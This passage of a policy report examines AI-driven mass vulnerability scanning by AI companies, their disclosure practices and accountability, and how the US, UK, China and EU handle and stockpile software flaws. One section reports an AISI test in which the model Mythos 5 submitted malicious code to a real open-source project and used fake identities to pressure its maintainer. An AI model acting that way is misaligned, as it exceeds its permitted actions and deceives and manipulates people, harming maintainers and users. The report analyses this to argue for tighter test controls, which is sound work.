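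Anthropic also said in May that the patch count was low because most of the 90-day deadlines had not yet passed, and that it expected many more patches soon. By November maintainers had patched more, but still only one in eight of the reported flaws. In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The head start is thus a good reason for AI companies to help Mozilla or Cloudflare early, but a weaker reason to scan volunteer projects in bulk, because finding a flaw early doesn't protect users until someone fixes it.

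### Projects as test beds

In June 2026 the Atlantic Council asked AI companies to be transparent and show restraint. It feared, among other things, that they would use open-source projects to test their models' abilities, with little regard for whether the code became safer.

Safety testing can also help software projects, as when a safety test turned up the Firefox flaw and Mozilla fixed it. A company that keeps searching long after it has run out of people to deal with the results is more worrying. Between 8 October and 2 November, Anthropic added almost 9,000 candidate flaws to its list, while outside firms reviewed only a few hundred more. Some of the new candidates may have come from projects that asked for scans, but the company was still producing findings many times faster than it could check them.

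Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, and it responds by agreeing on a pace with each project. This limits how fast it reports vulnerabilities but not how fast it searches for them.

A company could argue that a large surplus lets it report the worst flaws first. That is a fair reason to scan somewhat ahead of the reviewers, but it doesn't justify holding more than 28,000 candidates that nobody has reviewed or reported, since many will be out of date, or found by someone else, before anyone reaches them.

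### Findings as marketing

The Atlantic Council also objected to using flaws in shared code as "leverage to win enterprise contracts". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have a motive to do this. Anthropic's progress update in May promoted Claude Security alongside the results of its open-source scans. OpenAI lists its open-source totals on the page that invites companies to deploy Daybreak. It also lets security vendors build GPT-5.5 into their products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026). Google has turned CodeMender from a research tool into a managed service for businesses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*.

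Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has most directly questioned whether Glasswing was an overhyped marketing campaign, because Anthropic launched it with a claim of thousands of serious flaws and very little public evidence. By 9 November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026. Attackers had exploited two of the 442.

These numbers help check the publicity, but they don't measure how much good the programme has done. Many flaws never get a CVE record, and maintainers haven't yet fixed most of the ones Anthropic reported. A low number of attacks could mean that fixes are arriving in time or that attackers had little use for the flaws. VulnCheck has a commercial interest too, since it sells vulnerability data. Cornelißen compared its figures with Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that some of the criticism is valid and some misreads the numbers.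 Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when he published his article on the dispute.

Anthropic's best defence is that its dashboard includes figures that make poor advertising, such as the low patch rate and the duplicates. It also warns that the number of patches is a more reliable guide to impact than its 94.2% rate of confirmed findings. OpenAI's undated totals look more like advertising, because they don't show how many of the 858 issues were real or how many of the accepted patches have reached users.

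A company's findings can be correct even if its motive is commercial, but that motive encourages it to announce how many flaws it has found, since this number is impressive and easy to increase. It also encourages the company to favour famous projects over obscure ones that may need more help.

### Knowing about flaws before anyone else

When OpenAI finds a flaw in someone else's code, a member of its disclosure team checks whether OpenAI uses that code and, if so, alerts the relevant staff. Anthropic has promised to scan every open-source package it adopts in future. A company is sensible to protect itself, and doing so makes nobody else less safe. But the company fixes its own systems weeks or months before other users, including some of its competitors, hear of the problem.

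Linux distributors that get early notice may use it only to protect their own users, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's disclosure policy sets a similar limit on how the company may use a flaw before it becomes public. OpenAI restricts access to the internal mailing list it uses for disclosures, which makes a leak less likely. A written rule should also forbid using undisclosed flaws in sales demonstrations or passing them to favoured customers.

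### Who can hold them to their rules

Both companies can also depart from their own terms. OpenAI states that its policy creates no contract or rights, and that the company may deviate from it. Anthropic describes most of its deadlines as aims. It says in its policy that a human researcher has generally reviewed each finding it reports, yet it sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly, without an independent check by its outside firms. In some cases the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, but Anthropic hasn't said how many.

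Anthropic's deadlines have slipped as well. Besides the ten overdue findings that Garrity counted in June, 168 more were due to reach the 90-day limit within a month. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger then went without an update until early September. On 16 November, when it announced shorter deadlines for 2027, Anthropic acknowledged that it still had overdue reports of high and critical severity, but didn't say how many. It was giving those maintainers another 30 days and would then publish, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

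In *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, Zorz (2026) remarked that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Anthropic's leniency may have protected users, but nobody outside the company could tell whether a particular delay was meant to help a struggling maintainer or was an oversight.

Garrity could catch the missed deadlines only because Anthropic sets deadlines and publishes a ledger. OpenAI has no deadline, and critics who ignore this when comparing the two companies will reward the one that reveals less.

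Project Zero has dealt with the same problem by allowing almost no exceptions, so an outsider can tell from the dates whether it kept its word. That strictness is easier to justify when it applies to a large vendor than to a volunteer. All three companies also helped found Akrites in June, which set out to give critical projects a single disclosure process, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Akrites may make the companies' conduct more consistent, but they would be answering to a body they helped create.

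### What an agent may do besides read code

In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards, so the incident can't show how often a model would behave this way in other conditions.

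A scanner doesn't need such freedom, because it can read the code, run a private copy and attack that copy without contacting anyone. The institute had left the internet open because agents need to download tools, but a scanner's operators can supply the tools in advance. Anthropic's OSS Scanner already builds projects in containers with no internet access. The institute now plans to require testers to justify internet access each time, and says tests should assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions. Companies running mass scans should adopt both rules.

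Sending the results is harder to regulate. If a named person had to send every report and patch, that person could catch an agent's mistakes and answer the maintainer's questions, but review, already a bottleneck, would get slower. Google's arrangement suggests a reasonable exception. CodeMender's patches go into private reports to projects that have joined OSS-Fuzz, so the agent doesn't choose whom to contact or which account to use. Scanning doesn't require an agent that can open accounts and write to strangers, and such an agent is much more dangerous.

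Relying on maintainers to catch hostile contributions that get through would be a mistake. A maintainer caught one in July, but someone sorting through hundreds of AI-written reports is less likely to notice.

### Duties for companies that scan

The Atlantic Council wants AI companies to publish combined, anonymised data on the types of flaw they find, which kinds of project are most secure, what discovery costs and how their exchanges with maintainers go. It also asks them to give maintainers infrastructure, guidance and direct support. Clear terms, deadlines and outside audits would address the accountability problems. The table compares what the three companies have adopted.

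| Duty | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published terms | Yes | Yes, but it may deviate from them | Yes, for OSS-Fuzz and Project Zero |
| Deadline for publication | 90 days; 30 or 45 for reports sent from January 2027 | None | 90 days for OSS-Fuzz and, until February 2027, Project Zero |
| Fix supplied with the report | Where possible | Yes, in Patch the Planet | For memory errors in C and C++ projects on OSS-Fuzz |
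| Money for repair | Share of the $12.5 million fund | $17 million in credits and direct support | Share of the $12.5 million fund |
| Combined data | Counts by stage and severity, but no costs | Totals for projects, issues and patches | A count of CodeMender's fixes |
| Outside audit | None in its policy | None in its policy | None announced |

OpenAI's lack of a deadline will suit many maintainers, and its exceptions let it publish when a project ignores a report. But OpenAI alone decides when a maintainer has been too slow. A generous deadline, with a published reason for each extension, would give maintainers nearly as much flexibility and let users see when a flaw had gone unfixed for too long.

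The companies have given too little money for repairs. OpenAI's largest pledge is $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months, for local governments, community banks, open-source maintainers and others. Those credits may help a maintainer find and fix flaws, but they don't pay for the maintainer's time, and they bring new users to OpenAI's products. Paying for that time need not be very expensive. At $72 an hour, a full working day on each of the 4,458 Anthropic reports still open in November would cost about $2.6 million, and a working week on each would cost about $13 million. Finding enough engineers who know the code would be harder, so projects should choose which engineers the money pays for.

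Anthropic argued in May that it couldn't fully describe its partners' findings without putting users at risk. That risk justifies withholding the details of an unfixed flaw, but not the average cost of a confirmed finding or the typical time a maintainer takes to reply, because an average over hundreds of projects doesn't identify any one of them. All three companies could publish these figures now without shortening anyone's embargo.

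The largest gap is the lack of outside audits. After the July incident, the UK institute said it would work with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, on an outside review. An AI company could invite a similar body to inspect its scan logs once or twice a year. The auditor could check how many findings the company holds, who has opened them and why it missed any deadlines. Most of these checks require only dates, access records and severity ratings, so the auditor would rarely need to see how a flaw works and would have little to leak.

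## Governments that find flaws and may keep them

An AI company usually gains by announcing a flaw it has found, at least once a patch is out. A government may gain more by telling nobody, because an unfixed flaw gives it a way into other people's computers. Police use such flaws to open suspects' phones, and spies use them to read foreign officials' email. Yet the same government runs tax offices, power stations and hospitals on much the same software and wants them to be safe. It can't fully serve both interests when it finds a flaw, because a patch protects its targets along with everyone else.

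The US National Security Agency (NSA) has long both collected foreign communications and protected the government's classified systems. Officials call the competing interests "equities" and weigh them through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

### How the US process works

The U.S. vulnerabilities equities process began in 2010 under a secret policy. The government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015) became public only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for it. Demands for openness grew when hackers began leaking NSA tools in 2016. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presents the unclassified charter of November 2017 as the Trump administration's response. The charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*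 (2017), makes disclosure the default. An agency may keep a flaw secret only if it can show an overriding interest in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

The charter covers flaws in open-source software as well as commercial products, provided they are newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw counts as publicly known once the vendor has heard of it. If an NSA analyst finds a qualifying flaw in an open-source encryption library, for example, the NSA must submit it as soon as practicable, with a description, a list of the affected products and a recommendation on whether to disclose it.

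The submission goes to a secretariat, which the NSA also runs. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, and those with a stake have five business days to agree or object. If one objects, the agencies' experts have seven business days to look for a compromise. Anything still in dispute goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and votes if it can't reach consensus. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council. With all these steps, a contested flaw can easily take a month or two to settle.

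The board has ten members: the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office, and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce. The NSA and the FBI take part through their parent departments. Other agencies may join when a flaw concerns them, but the health department has no regular seat, and no member represents vendors or maintainers.

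The charter lists the questions the board should ask. The defensive questions are how widely people use the product, how much harm an attack could do, how likely enemies are to discover or acquire the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The board should also ask how useful the flaw is for spying or police work, and whether the agency could get the same information another way. Finally, it should ask how relations with industry and other countries would change if they learned what the government had known.

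If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that submitted it tells the vendor, within seven business days where possible. If the board decides to keep the flaw, it reconsiders that decision every year until somebody discloses the flaw or the flaw becomes public.

### Flaws that never reach the board

The charter exempts flaws covered by agreements with partners or by sensitive operations. The details are in a classified annex. Agencies keep their own lists of exempt flaws and report them to the board's chair, but the other members learn only how many there are.

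An agency doesn't have to defend keeping a flaw secret if it buys the use of an exploit without the details of how it works. In 2016, the FBI paid outsiders to open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California, then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it had bought only the use of a tool. Healey argues in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the bureau should have told Apple.

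The same could happen with AI if a contractor runs the scans and sells an agency only the finished exploits, since the agency may then learn too little about the flaws to submit them. The charter would be stronger if it required agencies to buy the details of the flaws along with the exploits, though some sellers would then charge more or refuse to sell.

### Thirty-nine disclosures

For years, the US government's main public statistic was the NSA's 2015 statement that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. Vendors had already fixed some of the rest, and the agency had kept the others for national security reasons. The NSA didn't say how long it had used the 91% before disclosing them.

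Congress later required yearly reports on these flaws. Under the U.S. Code, the Director of National Intelligence must send the intelligence committees a classified count of the flaws submitted, disclosed and excluded from review. An unclassified appendix must give the number disclosed and the number known to have been patched. Zetter reports in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that Senator Ron Wyden published the first such appendix, with little notice, as the Biden administration was ending.

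ODNI's three-paragraph *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* states that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and ten were reconsidered from earlier years. The number patched "is unknown", because the intelligence agencies don't collect it. That is a weak excuse, since a clerk could check vendors' security notices for 39 flaws in a day or two.

The figure doesn't show how many flaws the government kept. Agencies disclosed most of the flaws they submitted if there were 45, but only about a tenth if there were 400. The ten reconsiderations show that the yearly review sometimes changes the outcome, and that the government had known about some flaws for a year or more before telling anyone who could fix them.

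### The British process

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published an outline of its own process in 2018. Its default, too, is to disclose flaws. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw, and harder cases go to a board and then to a committee chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body. They consider whether anyone could fix the flaw, how much the agencies need it, and how much damage it could do to British users. They review each decision to keep a flaw at least once a year, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees surveillance, checks the process.

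The chair of the British committee that decides whether to disclose flaws has a defensive job, whereas the NSA runs the secretariat for the American process. But the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency. Britain also publishes no count of the flaws it keeps or discloses.

The British government also runs its own scans. An AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws across 18 government departments, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026). Many may be mistakes in the departments' own systems, but any in shared libraries would affect everyone else who uses those libraries. If there were hundreds of such shared flaws, a process in which experts discuss flaws one at a time would struggle to handle them.

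### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was the NSA's name for an exploit against the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. An attacker could run code on another machine by sending it a specially written message, without needing a password or a click from anyone. The Washington Post reported in May 2017, citing former officials, that the agency had used the exploit for more than five years and gathered a great deal of intelligence with it, and that officials had discussed whether it was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

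In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. The first batch attacked firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a company's network. Healey concludes that the agency almost certainly should have told the makers, Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet, about the flaws. In 2014 the White House had said that it did not stockpile zero-days except for a clear security or law-enforcement need. Schneier (2016), in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, took the leak as proof that such assurances were false.

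The Shadow Brokers offered Windows tools for sale in January 2017. According to the Post, the NSA then warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March. On 14 April the group published EternalBlue for anyone to use. Investigators have never publicly explained how the NSA lost the tool.

On 12 May, a program called WannaCry began encrypting computers' files and demanding $300 in bitcoin, using EternalBlue to spread to other machines by itself. It reached more than 150 countries, according to The Washington Times (2017). In England it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run National Health Service hospitals and other services, and staff cancelled thousands of appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped most of the spread by registering a web address that the program checked before running. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June,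 NotPetya used the same exploit and did damage that the White House put at $10 billion. Both governments attributed it to the Russian military.

### What each side takes from the case

Defenders of retention point out that Microsoft's patch was available 59 days before WannaCry, and that the victims were mostly organisations that hadn't installed it. In their view, the NSA used a valuable flaw for years, warned Microsoft once it had lost control of it, and failed mainly at guarding its tools. Disclosing the flaw in 2012 would have ended the spying it made possible. Attackers could also have studied the patch and written their own exploit, though without the NSA's code they would have had to do the difficult work themselves.

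Critics reply that an earlier patch would have had years to spread and would have come installed on new computers. The NSA warned Microsoft only after a theft forced it to. Each year the agency used the tool also gave its staff, contractors and targets another chance to take it. The five years of intelligence gathering put hospitals at risk without giving them a say.

An agency can reveal an exploit by using it, even if nobody steals it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group linked to China, had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec suggested that the group might have reconstructed them from traffic it captured during an NSA attack. A flaw that an agency uses is therefore probably less secret than one it only stores. This weakens the argument for keeping flaws for their intelligence value,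 because a flaw has that value only if the agency uses it.

The critics have the better case on EternalBlue. The flaw affected hundreds of millions of computers, and an attack could spread without human help, so the harm from losing control of it was foreseeable. The case for keeping a flaw secret would be much stronger if it affected only a single model of foreign military radio.

### The debate over keeping flaws

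Rob Joyce, who ran cyber policy at the White House when the charter came out, made the government's case in a blog post. According to the summary in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), he argued that some flaws let the government watch "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". Fortune (2016) described a broader argument by Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, two former signals-intelligence employees. They said governments must stockpile bugs because, as more communications are encrypted, hacking the device at either end becomes the only way to read them.

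When a government discloses a flaw, it loses the use of that flaw and may also expose its past spying. Once the vendor publishes a patch, past targets can search their old records for signs of the attack and work out who spied on them.

Supporters of keeping flaws secret argue that others rarely rediscover them. RAND's 2017 study put the chance that outsiders would find and publish a stockpiled flaw at about 5.7% a year. If rivals rarely find the same flaws, a government that discloses one gives up an advantage while barely protecting anyone from foreign spies, who are using different flaws. American officials called flaws that only they could exploit NOBUS, for "nobody but us".

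Supporters of disclosure reply that RAND's figure is only a minimum. They also argue that governments can often rely on flaws that are already public, because many targets are slow to update. That would work against many criminal suspects, though not against a careful foreign ministry.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how often others find the same flaw. If they rarely do, the government can use the flaw for years with little extra danger to the public. More frequent rediscovery weakens the case for keeping flaws, because they stop working for the government sooner and enemies may be using them in the meantime.

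### How AI changes the calculation

AI seems to have raised rediscovery rates for popular software. The table uses the three illustrative yearly rates from the earlier risk model. It assumes an agency holds 50 flaws and loses each one as soon as someone else finds it.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Flaws left after one year | Time until half are gone | Finds needed each year to keep 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
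| 6% | 47 | 11 years | 3 |
| 20% | 40 | 3 years | 10 |
| 80% | 10 | 5 months | 40 |

At the highest rate, four-fifths of the stock would be gone before the board's first yearly review. A quarterly review would suit AI-found flaws better, and the board could also reopen a case whenever a similar flaw turns up nearby.

A hint about a flaw may now be enough for someone to find an exploit with AI. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose own agents could find an exploit from only a rough idea of what it was about, before the public had a patch. A government that keeps a flaw secret must now also prevent rumours about it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably speeding up both the discovery of flaws and attacks on them.

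*AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) summarises a related argument by the cryptographer Matthew Green. If technology companies use AI to search their products continuously and patch what they find, police and spies may run short of the flaws they depend on, even without better encryption. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos We've Opened Pandora's Box* predicts that agencies will lose access they have relied on for years and scramble to replace it with their own AI.

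Mass AI scanning could make governments more or less willing to disclose the flaws they find. Each flaw becomes easier to replace, so an agency loses less by giving one up. But if vendors fix most of the flaws in the best-defended products, such as phones and browsers, the few that remain will be worth more, and an agency will be keener to keep them. Kimi K3's failure on ExploitBench suggests that working exploits for such products are still scarce outside the leading labs, even though finding flaws is now easy.

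AI makes it hard to justify keeping flaws in ordinary open-source libraries secret. Many people are scanning these libraries, so an agency's advantage would be brief, and the code runs in millions of places. The government could adopt a rule that it must disclose within days every flaw its AI finds in widely used open-source code, unless a senior official signs a written exception. The board would then not have to discuss hundreds of cases one by one.

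Michael Daniel helped build the present system and publicly defended it as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. He and Jason Healey now argue that the large number of flaws AI will find requires a different approach to keeping them (Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*).

### The NSA's own scans

The NSA already has access to the kind of model that is causing the flood of newly found software flaws. Curry (2026), in *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, reported that the agency was among the organisations that received Mythos Preview and was looking for flaws in Microsoft's software. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the NSA started with its own systems and then, by the Financial Times' account, explored offensive uses. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber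 operations,' report claims* reports that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The Financial Times relied on unnamed people familiar with the arrangement, and it is unclear whether anyone has used the model in a live operation.

Any new flaw that the NSA found in Windows this way should go through the equities process, unless an exemption applies. Project Glasswing's terms allow partners to share findings but don't require it, so whether Microsoft hears about a flaw depends on a board that meets in secret.

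The government may also get the next models first. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued in June, lets AI developers voluntarily give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The order provides for limits on how the government uses a model, but leaves the government to work them out with the developers. Those limits should cover what happens to flaws found during the 30 days, when only the developer and the government have the model.

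### Whether spies could use what outsiders report

The same order created Gold Eagle, a clearing house where companies can send AI-found flaws to be checked and passed on for repair. The order directed the Treasury to set it up in consultation with several officials, including the Secretary of War acting through the NSA's director, which gives the NSA a say in its design. The order does not specify whether NSA staff may read the submissions, and it mentions neither the equities process nor intelligence use.

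The law firm Wiley's client note *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) lists Gold Eagle's three managers as the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so its access is plausible but unconfirmed. CISA's description of the program, as Wiley reports it, covers only checking flaws and getting them fixed. The note advises companies on the legal risks of taking part and doesn't discuss spies using the flaws.

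The 2010 equities policy expressly covered flaws that the private sector or foreign allies disclosed to the government. The 2017 charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw, which is broad enough to include such disclosures. However, it exempts flaws from security researchers and incident response that are meant for rapid disclosure, and Gold Eagle's purpose is to get flaws fixed. The charter also doesn't apply if the maintainer has already heard about the flaw. On this reading, most submissions would never come before the equities board.

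That is partly reassuring, because the board couldn't vote to withhold the flaws. But the process only settles whether to disclose a flaw, and doesn't stop an agency from using one while the maintainer writes a patch or users put off installing it. With most of Anthropic's reported flaws still unpatched in November, that period could last many months. An NSA team with access to the queue could exploit a flaw throughout without asking anyone's permission to keep it.

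The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may offer some protection. It limits the government to using shared threat information for listed purposes, chiefly defence, identifying threats and flaws, and certain criminal investigations, and these do not include spying on a foreign ministry. Wiley advises companies to check whether Gold Eagle submissions qualify for the act's protections. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. A company could ask for the same limits in its contract with Gold Eagle.

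The government already has suitable wording in a template that CISA gave federal agencies in 2020 for inviting reports about their own systems. In it, agencies promise to use the reports "for defensive purposes only". Gold Eagle could make the same promise, log who opens each report and let an inspector general check the log. Without that promise, a foreign company or maintainer has good reason to send findings elsewhere, and the clearing house can't do its job if people avoid it.

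Shutting the NSA out completely could mean that nobody notices when a researcher submits a flaw the agency has been keeping secret. Once someone else has found the flaw, the agency should immediately disclose what it knows. Finding these matches requires either showing the NSA the submissions or showing the clearing house the NSA's stock of flaws, and neither side would like that. A few CISA staff with security clearances could compare the two lists and report only the matches.

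### China's 2021 rule

Reporting flaws to Gold Eagle is voluntary. Since 1 September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. Few vendors can write a patch that quickly, so the ministry builds up a collection of unfixed flaws. The rule also restricts publication of flaws before a patch exists and bars people from giving undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

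The reports may reach China's spies. In research published by the Atlantic Council in 2023, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry's database shares reports with other bodies, including a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rule probably explained why hackers based in China were using more zero-days. That evidence is circumstantial, because zero-day attacks by all kinds of groups had reached a record in 2021. The evidence that spies could get the reports is stronger than the evidence linking the reports to any particular attack.

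*Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) dates China's effort to reshape its zero-day market to 2016, before the rule, and asks whether the United States could match it in a conflict. Some American officials will see this as a reason to keep more flaws. It is also a reason to fix them faster, since neither country can use a flaw once it is patched.

The Chinese government also expects to hear about flaws in other people's software. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported Log4Shell to the Apache Software Foundation in November 2021, as a responsible researcher would. The ministry said it learned of the flaw from someone else more than two weeks later, and it suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months. The two-day reporting deadline covers flaws in a vendor's own products, so Alibaba may not have broken any rule, but the suspension probably put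 pressure on other companies to report such flaws to the ministry.

A Chinese company that used Kimi K3 to scan foreign open-source projects could still report the flaws it found to their maintainers. As the rule is worded, the company could not send the same undisclosed flaws to an American clearing house or a foreign coalition. Any international scheme for removing duplicate reports would therefore miss whatever Chinese scanners find.

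### Europe's reporting duty

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, governments also receive reports of unpatched flaws, but far fewer. The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, more than a year ahead of most of the act. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available. The reports go through one platform to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Open-source stewards have a similar duty to the extent that they help develop the product.

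Almost nothing that a mass scan finds would qualify, since VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of Anthropic's published flaws. At least one attacker already knows about any flaw that does qualify, so another government learning of it adds less risk than it would for a secret flaw. It still adds some risk, since a flaw used by one spy agency can be new to another.

In October 2023, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that the duty would give dozens of government agencies a running list of unpatched flaws. They asked lawmakers to forbid using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack. The final act lets the national team that first receives a report delay sharing it with other countries on security grounds, but does not include the ban. EU governments could still adopt the ban themselves, and should do so while the reporting platform is new.

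The act will also require some companies to share the flaws they find, which Project Glasswing's terms don't. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer selling in the EU that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written.

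## Clearing houses run by governments and industry

Until the European duty begins in December 2027, a company that finds a flaw in somebody else's open-source code can usually keep it to itself. If it wants to report the flaw, it now has several places to send it. Between May and July 2026, IBM and Red Hat, the security company Chainguard, the Linux Foundation, the US government and a forum for banks each announced a body that would collect AI-found flaws and get them fixed. These clearing houses differ in who pays for them, who hears about a flaw early and whether everyone gets the fix.

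### What the order asked Gold Eagle to do

President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearing house for software flaws found by AI. The clearing house was to "deconflict" scanning, which means stopping participants from unknowingly searching the same code. It was also to find and confirm flaws itself, decide which to repair first and help distribute patches.

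Participation in the White House's Gold Eagle initiative is voluntary. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't direct companies to make them. The initiative also received no new powers or money. The White House's launch statement (2026) refers to "existing authorities and resources", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Treasury had made no specific request for clearing-house funding for fiscal 2027.

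Gold Eagle opened on 14 July, 12 days late. According to SC Media, the administration hadn't yet said which agency would run it from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. On a press call reported in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior White House official said that engineers from industry and government were ranking and fixing flaws together, and that closed models such as Mythos would help find them. Gold Eagle was taking in flaws while administrators were still building a system for reporting them to the people affected without leaks.

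The Treasury was an odd choice to lead the work, though the fact that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos partly explains it. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security told Cybersecurity Dive that disclosure depends on trust, and that the Treasury lacks the relationships with researchers and maintainers that CISA and CERT/CC have built.

### VINCE and the people behind it

CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated disclosures since 1988. It is useful when a researcher can't reach a vendor, or when dozens of vendors need to hear about the same flaw at once. Its staff coordinated by email until 2020, when they launched VINCE, a web platform where the person reporting a flaw, the affected vendors and the coordinators can discuss a case together. Some people who report flaws can stay anonymous.

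Accounts differ on how Gold Eagle connects to VINCE. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a client note from the law firm K&L Gates, describes a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and sends selected ones to VINCE. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* describes a tool that works inside VINCE. CISA's guidance, quoted in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, is that people with ordinary reports should keep using VINCE, which fits the first account slightly better.

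Either way, the reports end up with the same small staff. Paul Ruggiero of the institute told Cybersecurity Dive that software would analyse and rank the reports before CERT/CC considered them for disclosure. Moussouris said CERT/CC didn't have the funding for enough analysts, and that reports could wait weeks or months. Software can remove duplicates before people see them, but Anthropic's backlog shows how slow checking the rest can be, even with six outside firms.

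The government doesn't seem to have published any Gold Eagle results since August. It could release totals without exposing anyone, as Anthropic does on its dashboard. Moussouris urged it to record a baseline at the start. In Luta Security's critique, she suggested measuring how many flaws get fixed, how long that takes and how often the same bugs return. Without those figures, even people inside the programme will struggle to tell whether it has helped.

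Dan Lorenc of Chainguard expects most people to keep reporting flaws to maintainers first, and to turn to Gold Eagle when something "needs national coordination". That seems sensible, since most of the flaws that a mass scan finds don't need a government department. A flaw in an encryption library that power companies use would be a good case for national coordination, because the maintainers don't know who runs those systems and the government often does.

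### A finding's path through Akrites

The Linux Foundation launched Akrites on 25 June with 19 founding members, mostly technology companies and banks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each member must lend one to ten engineers and pay a fee for one of three tiers, Associate, General or Premier. The Linux Foundation (2026) also said the Alpha-Omega fund would provide initial funding.

Christopher Robinson, now technology chief of both Akrites and OpenSSF, described to Infosecurity Magazine how Akrites handles a reported flaw. If a member bank's model finds a memory error in a popular image library, for example, the bank sends in a report with a patch. A shared response team ranks the report using lists of issues that members drew up, giving priority to reports from two commercial schemes, Athena and Lightwell. The team then tests the proof of concept and the patch, and uses a model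 to look for overlapping reports. If the flaw is new, the team sets an embargo under the library's own policy, contacts the maintainers and gives them the patch to review. It publishes the details after the embargo ends and the maintainers accept the patch.

Francis Perron, who directs the response team, told the oss-security mailing list in August that Akrites wouldn't send raw findings to projects. By default it would confirm a flaw, remove duplicates and prepare a patch before disclosing anything, though projects with different structures might get exceptions. He was answering a worry that Akrites would duplicate the Linux distributors' private list, which handles only the last stage, when a fix exists and distributors need time to package it.

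Perron's approach spares maintainers a lot of sorting, but they know the code best and may hear about the flaw late. An outside engineer could spend a week on a patch that a maintainer would quickly reject. Perron also promised to try to involve maintainers early in writing the fixes, which would avoid that waste but give them more unfinished work to review. Large projects with their own security teams will probably want to hear early, while a volunteer working alone may prefer a finished patch.

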